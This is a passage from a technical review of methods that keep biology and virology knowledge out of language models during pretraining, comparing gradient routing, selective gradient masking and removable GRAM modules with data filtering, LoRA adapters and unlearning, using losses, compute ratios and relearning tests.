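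The results fit this account. Whenever some labels were missing, routing raised the loss on tree stories more than filtering did, immediately and after the model retrained on 64 tree stories. The control model without routing hardly changed when it lost its added neurons, so the deletion alone did not cause the higher loss.

A comparison with DEMix layers, a modular design from 2021, supports the second step of the explanation. In a DEMix model, each MLP layer has separate experts for different kinds of text, and only one is active at a time. Labelled tree stories went to a forget expert, and everything else, including unlabelled tree stories, went to a retain expert. The retain expert could not use anything the forget expert had learned, so it had to learn about trees separately. When any labels were missing, deleting the forget expert improved the model's predictions on tree stories.

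Routing lost its advantage when every tree story was labelled. Filtering then held up best against retraining, because the filtered model had never been trained on a tree story. RMU produced the highest loss at first, but retraining undid most of it. Once corrected for its general loss of quality, routing did about as well as RMU in the retraining test, and the two combined did better than either alone.

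That loss of quality was considerable. The more stories Cloud and colleagues routed, the worse the model became at predicting the stories it was supposed to keep. In their published samples, which come from models trained on more stories, the filtered model continued an opening about a big oak tree in fluent English, but wrote that the tree "was very shiny and bright, and his name was Bob". The routed model produced broken sentences, such as "So one day it got a yummy." The filtered model seems to lack knowledge of oak trees, and the routed model has also lost some of its grammar.

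Part of this may come from the negative masks. Cloud and colleagues describe a possible "tug of war", in which the original neurons push the probability of a routed word down while the new ones push it up. Deleting the new neurons would then leave only the downward push, and the higher loss would be weak evidence of where the knowledge had been. Their preliminary measurements suggest that this is not the whole explanation. In tree stories, the routed model had a higher loss than the filtered model on the tokens they had not routed, but a lower loss on the tokens they had routed. In the virology experiment, the negative mask was so close to zero that such a direct push can hardly have mattered.

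Labels in this experiment were also missing at random, which favours absorption. Labelled and unlabelled stories were alike, so features learned from one group were sure to help with the other. A virology filter is most likely to miss pages written in everyday words, and features learned from specialist papers may be less useful for predicting those pages. The virology experiment is closer to this situation because Cloud and colleagues chose its labels by vocabulary, and the effect was much weaker there.

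### Routing or filtering?

Nardo revived the comparison in a September 2025 forum post, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*. The post argued that a capable model trained on filtered text will still learn dangerous facts from mislabelled pages if those facts help it predict the pages. With routing, Nardo argued, the facts are already available in the designated neurons, so the model does not need to store them a second time.

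Nardo relied mainly on the story experiment, estimating from its published chart that loss rose by about 0.5 with routing and 0.3 with filtering when half the tree stories had labels, and by about 0.25 and 0.15 when a quarter did. Nardo also cited the rise of 0.182 in the virology experiment, but described it as the effect of deletion. That figure is the rise that remained after retraining, and deletion itself had hurt general text more.

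The post also argued that a single routed model with four removable regions could replace the 16 separately filtered models a developer would need to offer every combination of four sensitive subjects, and that developers could monitor those regions to see when a model was using sensitive knowledge. The virology experiment supports neither argument, because it used one subject and one region. Cloud and colleagues themselves suspected that simple attempts to give many concepts their own regions would raise the training loss.

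One commenter doubted the central claim because gradients that pass back through the designated neurons also reach earlier layers, which might learn the unwanted material and keep it after the deletion. The commenter put the chance of a significant effect at about 63%, then added that they had misread the post and that the relevant experiments already existed. Those experiments show that routing can beat filtering when labels are missing. But they measure the total effect of deletion, not how much the earlier layers had learned, so the commenter may still be partly right.

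Sanderson replied that filtering would probably be the better choice wherever both methods were feasible, because developers of leading models care a great deal about performance and routing reduces it more. For models with public weights, the main concern is whether further training brings the knowledge back. Sanderson judged that routing with sparse labels, as in the experiment with twenty tokens, still prevented this much less well than the filtering used by O'Brien and colleagues. More complete labels would narrow the gap, but they would also make filtering easier. Sanderson thought the main advantage of routing was that it still works when labels are too poor for a good filter.

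The available evidence tends to support Sanderson on public weights, though it includes no direct comparison of filtering and routing on virology. The filtered models resisted relearning through 300 million tokens of training, whereas the first test of the routed model retrained it on two papers. But the routed model was much smaller, and one study counted correct answers while the other measured loss, so the size of the gap is unknown. In a direct comparison on children's stories, the better method depended on how many labels were missing.

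Sanderson considered the loss in performance fairly small, but one of the researchers wrote in the discussion under their post that routing and deletion had hurt performance "a lot" in the story experiment. According to the post, even this result took careful tuning. The researchers also tried Expand, Route, Ablate on an already trained model, without success, so a developer has to choose the neurons before pretraining begins. They expected better results from masking the gradients of individual weights instead of whole neurons. Anthropic later drew on gradient routing to design removable modules for larger models.

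## Biology and its adjacent subjects in Wikipedia: selective gradient masking

Cloud and colleagues used twenty words to decide which text to route. In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the earlier paper, published an attempt to confine knowledge of biology as a whole. They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens, and wanted one that knew little biology but as much as possible about everything else. Some models trained on filtered text. Another trained on every article using selective gradient masking (SGTM), a form of gradient routing that reserves some weights for biology and deletes them after training.

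The labels came from Wikipedia's classifier, which scores each article on 64 topics. The researchers put every article under its highest-scoring topic, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, or roughly 137 million. Using one label per article is crude because an article on a virus might be labeled biology, one on the disease it causes medicine, and one on a past epidemic history, although all of them may explain what a virus is. None of the study's results is for virology alone.

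### What the two filters removed

The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the other topics most likely to contain biology. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on more of the remaining text.

Shilov and colleagues measured loss on held-out articles in biology, in the three adjacent subjects, and in general subjects (culture, geography, history and society). They then converted the losses into compute, much as Rathi and Radford had done for medicine. To do so, they trained unfiltered models of four sizes, from 34 to 254 million weights, and fitted a curve for each group of subjects:

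loss = α × C^(−β)

Here C is the training compute, and α and β are fitted numbers. They report the result as a penalty:

compute penalty = 1 − (compute needed for the same loss ÷ compute of the full unfiltered model)

A 95% penalty on biology means an unfiltered model would do equally well on biology with 5% of the compute. A negative penalty means the model did better than the unfiltered one.

| Model | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General subjects |
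|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM, after deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, did nearly all the damage to biology. Removing the adjacent subjects as well added one point to the biology penalty and raised the penalty on those subjects from 7% to 67%. Judged by average loss, medicine and chemistry articles taught the model little biology that it could not learn elsewhere. The biology articles did teach it some medicine, chemistry and earth science, since removing them alone caused the 7% penalty on those subjects.

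These figures, like the 7,000-fold slowdown in medicine, do not measure how many facts a model has kept, and the study did not test individual facts. Even the strict filter did not remove biographies of scientists or histories of epidemics, which are likely to contain definitional facts.

Small penalties may be partly noise. The weak filter left room for only about 4% more text on other subjects, so a 10% gain on general subjects is surprisingly large. If β were 0.05 (an invented value), a 10% change in compute would correspond to only a 0.5% change in loss, and slight variation between training runs could cause much of that.

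### How selective gradient masking works

In each of the model's 16 blocks, Shilov and colleagues reserved 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads. Attention heads work in parallel, each using its own weights to move information between positions. About 4.2 million weights, or 1.7% of the model, lead into and out of the reserved neurons and heads. The rest are ordinary weights, including the table that turns each token into its first vector.

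The training program then treats three groups of articles differently:

| Text | Forward pass (making the prediction) | Backward pass (computing gradients) | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled biology | As usual | The program sets the gradients of ordinary weights to zero | Reserved |
| A random 10% of the other articles | The program sets the reserved weights to zero | As usual | Ordinary |
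| The other 90% | As usual | As usual | All |

Biology articles can therefore change only the reserved weights, although the whole model takes part in predicting them. The random 10% trains the model to predict without its reserved weights, so deleting them later does less harm. Cloud and colleagues had no such step, and their model needed retraining after the deletion before it could predict general text again. SGTM sets the reserved weights to zero when training ends, then makes only a minor adjustment to the token scores.

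The remaining 90% is unlabelled text. It includes any biology that the classifier missed, such as a paragraph on infection in a medical article, and training on this missed biology can change every weight in the model.

SGTM also blocks gradients later than the earlier experiment did. Cloud and colleagues masked the gradient at a neuron's output during backpropagation. Suppose a weight in an early layer affects the loss through a reserved neuron and an ordinary one, which contribute −0.4 and −0.3 to its gradient. A mask on the ordinary neuron blocks the −0.3, so the early weight gets a gradient of −0.4 instead of the correct −0.7. The mask also leaves the ordinary neuron's outgoing weights free to learn from biology text. SGTM lets backpropagation finish, so the early weight gets the correct −0.7. It then uses that gradient if the weight is reserved and discards it if the weight is ordinary.

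The change made a large difference. When Shilov and colleagues applied the older kind of mask to Wikipedia, the finished model's losses on both biology and other text were about the same as the weak-filter model's after 20% of its training. They also tried versions of SGTM in which both kinds of text could update some of the ordinary weights. These versions predicted general text better, but gave a worse balance between removing biology knowledge and keeping the rest than either filter did.

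### Biology after the deletion

By the compute measure, SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter and did less harm to the adjacent subjects. The gap between 96% and 99% is a fourfold difference in compute, because an unfiltered model would need 4% of the full model's compute to match the strict filter on biology and 1% to match SGTM. The 99% is the least certain figure in the table because it is extrapolated from a curve whose smallest model was trained with about 1.8% of the full model's compute.

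Shilov and colleagues compared whole training runs to check whether SGTM raised biology loss only by making the model worse at everything. When a filtered model was as good on the retained subjects as the finished SGTM model, the filtered model's biology loss was still lower. This held whether the models were matched on general or adjacent subjects, and also when military topics were targeted for removal instead of biology.

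Despite its better balance, SGTM is not the better choice for every purpose. Its 38% penalty on the adjacent subjects is over five times the weak filter's 7%, so a developer of a medical model might prefer the weak filter, which retains slightly more biology but much more medicine. SGTM's penalty on general knowledge, reported as 6% in the study's main text and 5% in an appendix, is relative to the unfiltered model. Relative to the weak filter, which had improved on general subjects, SGTM's general performance corresponds to about 14% less compute.

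One likely reason for the harm to adjacent subjects is that their articles contain biology. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* gives some evidence for this. The researchers trained six models of the same size on Wikipedia, using SGTM for anything from none to all of the training steps to vary how well the models separated subjects. They then compared each model's average final-layer vectors for articles in each subject. The more SGTM they used, the further biology moved from everything else, but it moved away from the adjacent subjects only about two thirds as much as from the rest. The adjacent subjects also moved slightly away from the rest, although SGTM had treated both in the same way. The researchers suspect that unlabelled biology in the adjacent articles caused this shift. If so, part of a model's medical knowledge may also end up in the reserved weights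 and be lost when they are removed.

Another result affects how much SGTM shows about where knowledge lies. Before the deletion, the SGTM model already had an 85% penalty on biology, presumably because the biology articles could change only 1.7% of its weights. The deletion then reduced its equivalent compute from 15% to 1%. Much of the final result therefore came from preventing the model from learning biology, and only part from removing what the reserved weights had learned.

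Shilov and colleagues also tested a looser version with 256 reserved neurons per block, in which biology articles could update the token table and the outgoing weights of every MLP neuron as well. The penalty on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards. This model started out much more capable in biology, but after deletion it retained more biology knowledge than the weakly filtered model. A developer who wants one model with the knowledge and one without it would have to accept a compromise like this.

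### A broad rise in loss

Very different changes can produce the same rise in average loss. If the loss on ten tokens rises by 0.5 on average, every token may have become a little harder to predict, or the loss on one may have risen by 5 while the loss on the other nine stayed the same. Deleting weights can easily produce extreme losses on a few words by making them almost impossible for the model to write.

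Shilov and colleagues guarded against this in two ways. They first calibrated each model by training one extra number for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, which raises or lowers that token's score in every context. This can let the model produce a biological word again, but it cannot teach the model when to use it. They then plotted the loss of every token in the biology test articles. Compared with the filters, SGTM raised the loss of many tokens moderately and did not produce a group of tokens with extreme losses.

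The model had therefore become worse at biology text in general. We would expect this if it lacked the knowledge, but a weaker grasp of how biologists write could produce the same pattern. The plot does not separate specialist terms from everyday explanations, so it does not show whether the model got as much worse at basic statements about living things as at technical detail.

### How much biology it took to relearn biology

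For the relearning test, the researchers trained all the weights of each model on an even mixture of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched the unfiltered model's. For comparison, they also tested the unfiltered model after applying RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal vectors. The RMU model reached the target loss after 13 million tokens of biology, the weak-filter model after 85 million, and the strict-filter and SGTM models after 92 million each. 92 million tokens is about two thirds of all the biology text in the corpus.

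RMU had evidently left most of the knowledge in the weights, whereas the SGTM model learned biology about as slowly as models trained without any biology articles. Its lead over the weak filter, 25 training steps out of 350, is too small to matter.

The SGTM model was also slightly worse on general text, and it might have learned more slowly for that reason alone. Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models taken from earlier in training, when their loss on general subjects was about the same as SGTM's or slightly higher. This time, SGTM recovered at about the same time as the weak-filter model. Its biology loss fell faster than the weak-filter model's at first, then followed the same curve. The researchers take this as a sign that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. The knowledge that came back quickly may well account for most of SGTM's advantage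 over the weak filter in the original measurements.

The token counts depend heavily on the test. In *DETER*, a filtered model of similar size needed only 0.12 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model. This is probably in part because the researchers trained it on those papers alone and used the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest.

### Spanish stories with missing labels

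Nobody knows how much of Wikipedia's biology the labels missed. To control the labeling errors, Shilov and colleagues built a corpus in which they knew the correct label of every text. It had 466 million tokens of simple English children's stories and 718 million tokens of the same stories translated into Spanish by a language model. Spanish stood in for biology, and they aimed to train a model that could read only English. They hid some of the Spanish labels at random, as Cloud and colleagues had done with the tree stories.

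With perfect labels, the filter worked as well as anything could. But when it missed even 1% of the Spanish stories, about 7 million tokens, the model's loss on Spanish dropped sharply. With the same 1% missed, SGTM came close to the perfect filter. At every rate of missing labels above zero, SGTM kept the loss on Spanish higher than the filter or the older gradient routing did. However, it did worse on English. With 1% of labels missing, it did about as well there as the filtered model had after 80% of training.

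To express how much the model had learned from the unlabelled stories, Shilov and colleagues defined a quantity they call leakage. They trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, and recorded how the loss on Spanish fell as the amount grew. For any SGTM model, they could then look up how much Spanish would give an ordinary model the same loss:

leakage = Spanish tokens needed by an ordinary model ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens seen by the SGTM model

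With a fifth of the labels missing, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, its Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is the ratio of the second number to the first, or 0.0067. Filtering always has a leakage of 1, because the filtered model learns from a missed story just as an ordinary model would.

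In the largest model, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the labels missing. The researchers also tested models of 8, 18 and 34 million weights, and larger models consistently leaked less. They consider this encouraging for much larger models, especially since filtering may work less well as models grow. In research they cite on data poisoning, the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. A larger corpus filtered with the same error rate would contain more missed documents, and so might do more harm.

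The trend is provisional for three reasons. The models were all very small and covered only an eightfold range of sizes, which is a weak basis for predicting the behaviour of models a thousand times larger. Learning a field from scattered passages also differs from picking up a planted behaviour. Finally, the researchers did not calibrate the models for the leakage test, to simplify the comparison between sizes, so some of the high loss on Spanish may come from words that the deletion had made artificially improbable. In that case, the true leakage would be higher.

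### Which weights the unlabelled text changes

Low leakage suggests that the unlabelled Spanish stories mostly trained the reserved weights, even though no mask directed them there. Cloud and colleagues had predicted this effect, absorption, and Shilov and colleagues looked for it in the gradients. They took a bilingual model trained with perfect labels, gave it new stories in both languages without any masking, and measured how strongly each story would change the two groups of weights:

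relative gradient norm = size of the gradient ÷ size of the weights

The ordinary weights far outnumber the reserved ones, so dividing by the size of the weights makes the groups comparable. Spanish stories produced much stronger relative changes in the reserved weights than in the ordinary ones. They also changed the reserved weights much more than English stories did. English stories mainly changed the ordinary weights.

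This supports absorption, but less fully for the ordinary weights, which remain after deletion, because English text changed them only slightly more than Spanish text did. The researchers suggest that the direction of a gradient matters as well as its size, since a large change can occur without teaching the model any Spanish. They did not test this explanation. The measurements were also taken after the model had learned to separate the languages, so they cannot show where the model stored Spanish early in training, when the reserved weights were no better at it than the rest.

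### When SGTM beats a filter

The claim that SGTM outperforms filtering holds most clearly when labels are incomplete. In the bilingual corpus, Shilov and colleagues varied how many Spanish stories were left unlabelled and how many English ones were wrongly labelled as Spanish. Unless every Spanish story was labelled, SGTM generally removed more of the model's knowledge of Spanish than filtering did, and its advantage was greatest when between 40% and 80% were labelled. When all of them were labelled, filtering removed just as much. Models trained with SGTM were worse at English than filtered ones under most combinations of errors, and the gap was widest when the labels were good, so a developer with an accurate classifier would have the least reason to use SGTM.

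In all these tests the errors were random, as they had been with the tree stories. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), which applies routing to reinforcement learning, contrasts random errors with systematic blind spots. A virology classifier would probably have both. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English because the two share few words, whereas a sentence about viruses in a school article shares nearly all its words with other school articles.

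The Wikipedia experiment is more realistic in this respect, since its labelling errors arose naturally. But SGTM was compared there only with filters that removed whole articles. A token-level filter like Rathi and Radford's might have removed the biology from a medical article and kept the rest, and no one has yet compared such a filter with SGTM on the same corpus. Biology was also more common in the training text than a dangerous subject would be. A rarer subject would give the reserved weights fewer labelled examples to specialize from.

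The models were too small to score meaningfully on WMDP-Bio, so the only evidence on biology is their losses. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that losses may not reflect what a model can do with its knowledge, and they describe the experiments as a proof of concept. They also expect an SGTM model to use biology supplied in a prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) have since tested a related method in models with up to 5 billion weights, and virology papers were one of the categories they aimed to remove.

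## Virology papers confined to a removable module

Shilov and colleagues reserved one set of weights for all of biology. Roland and colleagues reserved separate sets for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code, so that a developer could switch each subject on or off in a finished model. They call the method GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. A vetted vaccine laboratory could use the model with its virology module, and everyone else could use it without. AE Studio, a technology company, ran the study in collaboration with Anthropic. The study is the largest test so far to treat virology as a separate category.

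### What counts as virology

The main models have 800 million weights and trained on about 16 billion tokens:

| Text | Collection | Treated as | Tokens (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | FineWeb-Edu | General | 13,400 | 83.2% |
| Code in languages other than Lisp | The Stack | General | 2,400 | 14.9% |
| Papers on general subjects | A preprint archive | General | 160 | 1.0% |
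| Virology papers | Europe PMC | Specialist | 40 | 0.25% |
| Nuclear physics papers | A US government archive and the preprint archive | Specialist | 40 | 0.25% |
| Cybersecurity papers | The preprint archive | Specialist | 40 | 0.25% |
| Lisp code | The Stack | Specialist | 40 | 0.25% |

A document's label depends only on the collection it came from. Every paper in the set from Europe PMC, an open archive of biomedical literature, counts as virology, while FineWeb-Edu pages count as general text even if they are entirely about viruses. The experiment therefore tests what happens to knowledge from one set of specialist papers. Knowledge about viruses from the web pages goes into the general part of the model.

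The general papers serve as a control. Scientific papers have their own headings, citation styles and formatting, and a model that had never trained on one would predict virology papers badly even if it knew the subject. Roland and colleagues converted the general and specialist papers to text in the same way, so that the model could learn these conventions from either. The control works better for nuclear physics than for virology, because the preprint archive mostly holds physics, mathematics and computer science, and biomedical papers have conventions of their own. Removing the virology module may therefore remove some of the model's familiarity with biomedical conventions as well as its knowledge of virology.

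### A small module in every layer

Each MLP layer of the 800-million-weight model has 6,400 ordinary neurons, which form its core. Roland and colleagues added four modules of 640 neurons to every layer, one for each specialist subject. The model represents each token as 1,600 numbers, so every neuron has 1,600 incoming and 1,600 outgoing weights. Over 24 layers, one subject's module has

24 × 640 × (1,600 + 1,600) = 49.2 million weights

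An MLP layer's output is the sum of what its neurons contribute, so a program can include or leave out a module without touching the core:

output(x) = core(x) + t · module(x)

The module is on when t is 1 and off when t is 0. Roland and colleagues also tried values in between. Performance rose steadily with t on virology papers and stayed level on general text, so a developer could in principle give a user partial access to the module. The attention weights have no modules and count as part of the core.

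The training rules depend on the label. On general text, the core makes the prediction and learns from it. One time in five, the program also switches on a random module, so that the core still works well when a module is on.

When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module predict the text together. The module always learns from the paper, while the core learns from it at random, with a probability of 0.5 in the 800-million-weight model. That model's core therefore learned from roughly 20 million of the 40 million virology tokens. Anthropic's summary describes a simpler version, in which the core is frozen whenever the model trains on specialist text.

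### What a compute ratio of 0.60 means

All the results are losses, which Roland and colleagues convert into a compute ratio. The point of comparison is a baseline, an ordinary Transformer trained on all the text, including the specialist papers:

compute ratio = steps the baseline needed to reach the same loss ÷ steps in the baseline's whole run

To find the top number, they measured the baseline's loss on each kind of text about 100 times during training and fitted a curve:

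loss = A × (steps + s₀)^(−α)

The letters A, s₀ and α stand for fitted numbers. Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and ends with a loss of 2.50 on virology papers. A second model, with its virology module off, has a loss of 2.63 on the same papers. If the baseline reached 2.63 at step 6,000, the second model's compute ratio is 0.60, meaning that it predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 60% of its training.

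These two losses are invented, but they fit a curve with an α of 0.1 and differ by only about 5%. Like the compute measures in the earlier studies, the ratio is not a count of facts. It can exceed 1 if a model does better than the finished baseline.

These ratios also can't be compared with the figures from the Wikipedia experiment. Shilov and colleagues reported a 99% penalty on biology, which would be a ratio of 0.01, but they compared their model with smaller models that had finished training. Roland and colleagues compare theirs with earlier stages of one model of the same size. The corpora also differ, since the Wikipedia experiment routed every article labelled biology, and GRAM routes only the virology papers.

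### How much the core should learn from specialist text

Letting the core learn from virology papers seems to defeat the purpose. Roland and colleagues measured the trade-off in models with 26 million weights, trained on two million children's stories with topic labels. Four topics, including aliens and deadlines, had modules. The table gives compute ratios for the two extremes:

| Probability that specialist text updates the core | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after brief retraining |
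|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

As the core learns from a larger share of the specialist stories, the model does better on general stories and on the topics it keeps, but also on the topics it should have lost. When the core learns from all of them, the model remains good at those topics, and a little retraining brings it nearly level with the baseline. Removal works best when the share is 0, though the model then does somewhat worse on everything else. Roland and colleagues recommend a share between 0.3 and 0.5.

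The other setting, how often a random module is active during training on general text, works only at intermediate values. When no module was ever active on general text, the core scored 0.98 on general stories with all modules off but only 0.87 with one on. When one was always active, the core came to depend on the modules, and its score fell to 0.79 without them. At intermediate values, it scored about 0.93 both with all modules off and with one on.

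Cloud and colleagues had suspected that giving many concepts their own regions would raise the training loss. The results on stories are somewhat reassuring, since the score on general stories stayed near 0.88 with 4 to 20 removable topics. Removal became slightly weaker as the same amount of specialist text was spread over more topics.

### Filtering, adapters and unlearning at 800 million weights

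Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three alternatives on the real papers. To test filtering, they trained five models, one on general text only and four on general text plus one specialist subject each.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, starts from a model trained on general text only. The developer freezes it and trains a small add-on for each subject, called an adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapter supplies two narrow matrices, B and A, and the model uses

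W + B · A

Deleting the adapter returns the model to exactly what it was before training on any specialist papers. The adapters had the same number of weights as GRAM's modules.

MaxEnt, short for "maximum entropy", is an unlearning method. It trains the finished baseline further so that, on the forget set, its probabilities are spread as evenly as possible over all tokens, while its loss on the retain set stays low. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.

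The table averages results over five configurations, in which the model keeps either none of the four specialist subjects or only one. For the last column, Roland and colleagues retrained each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject.

| Method | Separate models needed | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
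| Filtering | 5 | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
| GRAM | 1 | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| LoRA | 1 | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| MaxEnt | 5 | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

With its modules off, GRAM predicts text on the removed subjects about as badly as models that never trained on them. MaxEnt looks best before retraining, but retraining closes 83% of the gap between its score and the baseline's, compared with 19% for GRAM and 10% for filtering. The earlier studies found that retraining also easily reverses RMU and circuit breaking. GRAM is slightly easier to reverse than filtering or LoRA, by a margin larger than the reported uncertainty, as one would expect if its core learned something from the papers.

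LoRA removes slightly more specialist knowledge than GRAM, resists retraining slightly better and, like GRAM, needs only one model. The results hardly changed when Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as adapters, or LoRA's adapters as small MLPs. The methods differ in when the model trains on the specialist text, and on these averages the timing makes little difference.

GRAM did better than LoRA when a user needed several subjects at once. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.985 on virology papers and LoRA scored 0.951. With all four subjects on, GRAM scored 0.948 and LoRA scored 0.780, even though GRAM had never trained with all its modules on together. GRAM's score on general text fell from 0.960 to 0.902. The result still gives some support to Nardo's argument that one model with four removable regions could replace 16 filtered ones.

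The results have changed between versions of the study. In a conference abstract for an earlier version, Roland and colleagues used biology as the category instead of virology and called the method a gradient-routed mixture of experts. They reported 30% on the removed subjects, apparently on a similar measure, and said the method preserved capabilities better than LoRA. In the later version, the figure is 54% and the two methods preserve capabilities about equally well. Because the results depend so much on the set-up, they are a poor guide to what a developer would get from a different corpus.

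### Why removal stops so far above zero

Much of a specialist paper is ordinary English and general science, which the baseline and a filtered model both learn from other text. A ratio of 0.53 for models that never trained on the specialist papers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that filtering failed. The ratio can be near zero only if the removed text has little in common with the remaining text.

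The differences between subjects fit this explanation. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp code, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. Lisp has an unusual syntax that a model can learn little about from other code. Cybersecurity papers are written in ordinary technical English, and general computing text also covers their topics. Scores on the stories varied similarly, with a model trained on none of the four special topics scoring 0.64 on stories about deadlines and 0.90 on stories set in bygone eras.

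Lisp therefore lowers the average considerably, which makes the removal of virology look more effective than it was. Each subject is off in four of the five configurations, so all four subjects count equally in GRAM's overall score of 0.543. Their scores therefore add up to about 2.17, and subtracting the three above leaves about 0.69 for virology. The same calculation for filtering gives about 0.65. These are rough estimates, because they assume that a subject's score does not depend on which other module is on. If they are about right, a model without the virology papers predicts such papers as well as the baseline did about two thirds of the way through its training.

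Shared facts, as well as shared language, probably contribute to this. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) tested individual facts with a related method. They trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. In each MLP layer, 500 neurons were always on, and each article also had its own combination of 100 neurons from a common pool of 8,000. To remove an article, they replaced its combination with that of the most similar article.

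For each fact, Ghosal and colleagues compared the probability of the right answer with that of plausible wrong ones. Removing an article barely affected facts that also appeared in other articles. The model lost most of the facts that appeared only in the removed article, but it kept some. A model retrained from scratch without the article also got these right, so they conclude that the model could infer them from related text.

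A virology paper is likely to contain all these kinds of fact. Its own measurements may appear nowhere else, its background section repeats what many sources say, and some of its statements follow from general biology. Removing the paper should mainly affect facts found only there, and should affect widely repeated definitions least. Ghosal and colleagues count the survival of such definitions as a success because they aim to remove a source and leave the topic alone, but it is a limitation for a developer who wants to remove the whole subject.

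### When half the labels are missing

In the comparisons so far, every document had a label. Roland and colleagues also trained models with 400 million weights after removing the labels from half the data. For filtering and LoRA, they treated the unlabelled half as general text, so those models trained on half of the specialist papers without restriction. For GRAM, they switched on every module for unlabelled text and let all the weights learn from it.

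GRAM then scored 0.60 on the removed subjects with its modules off, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. Its score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage on the removed subjects to absorption, since no training rule directed the unlabelled papers to the right module.

Retraining cut GRAM's lead over the filtered model from 0.25 to 0.09. GRAM rose from 0.60 to 0.76, while the filtered model stayed at 0.85, presumably because half a million tokens added little to the specialist text it had already learned from. Some of what the deletion removed was evidently easy to restore, as with the SGTM model on Wikipedia.

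Wrong labels are also a harder problem than missing ones. In the main mixture, a web page about viruses is wrongly labeled as general text. The core learns from the page, usually while the virology module is switched off and cannot absorb its content. Roland and colleagues list non-random labeling errors as a subject for further research, and a developer who labels text by its source will make many of them.

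### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

In the last large experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes and increased the text in proportion, from about one billion tokens to almost 100 billion. Specialist text stayed at 1% of the amount of general text. They report compute ratios for models that keep virology and lose the other three subjects:

| Weights | Removed, filtering | Removed, GRAM | After retraining, filtering | After retraining, GRAM |
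|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.665 | 0.704 | 1.051 | 1.089 |
| 200 million | 0.540 | 0.567 | 0.787 | 0.843 |
| 800 million | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.579 | 0.613 |
| 2 billion (one run) | 0.427 | 0.434 | 0.474 | 0.502 |
| 5 billion (one run) | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.449 | 0.448 |

Removal leaves larger models further behind the baseline. GRAM and LoRA both give results close to those of filtering at every size. On general text, GRAM stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 throughout.

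Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, even from specialist papers, and that a filtered model can learn these features from other text. A larger baseline model masters these features and then learns subject-specific knowledge, which the filtered model cannot get from general text. Rathi and Radford's results for medicine fit this explanation, since their filter also set larger models back more.

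These scores come from models that kept their virology, so they don't show a growing gap on virology, although the summary on the Roland and colleagues blog describes the trend that way. At 800 million weights, the scores for Lisp, cybersecurity and nuclear physics average 0.493, almost exactly the value in the table. The trend may well hold for virology too.

The baseline for these ratios also improves with model size. A ratio of 0.42 at 5 billion weights means that the restricted model predicts the removed subjects as well as an unrestricted model of that size after about 42 billion tokens, which is much better than any of the small models could do. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

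The figures after retraining need more caution. Every model size got the same amount of retraining text, about half a million tokens per subject. This was 22% of the baseline's specialist text on each subject for the smallest model, but only 0.2% for the largest. A smaller share should recover less, as Roland and colleagues note, so the increase in resistance with model size partly results from how they designed the test.

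*DETER* reports no such growth for filtering. Its filtered models needed between 0.10 and 0.13 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with the unfiltered model at every size from 113 million to 1.03 billion weights. They had an easier target because the unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages, whereas GRAM's baseline had trained on the specialist papers themselves. A little practice with the style of medical papers probably closed much of the gap. Resistance did grow with model size in *DETER* when the training also pushed the model, at regular intervals, to predict medical text badly. Those models needed 0.39 million tokens at the smallest size and 2.09 million at the largest.

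The GRAM experiment ran each of its two largest model sizes only once, so the flattening between them could be a real slowdown or chance. At 5 billion weights, GRAM with its virology module on scored 1.51 on virology papers, equivalent to training the baseline for about 1.5 times as long. That score is a clear outlier, since GRAM scored between 0.94 and 1.02 at the smaller sizes.

Roland and colleagues attribute the jump to a change in procedure. A training program often adds up the gradients from several small batches before it changes any weights. In the smaller GRAM models, each sum covered only one kind of text, which weakened the modules, so the researchers raised another setting to compensate. At 5 billion weights, they mixed the kinds of text within each sum and did not change the other setting. A check at 200 million weights, with one run of each version, supports this explanation.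 Mixing raised GRAM's score on the subjects it kept from 0.75 to 1.11 but barely changed its score on the removed subjects, from 0.70 to 0.69. The jump therefore probably does not affect the removal figures.

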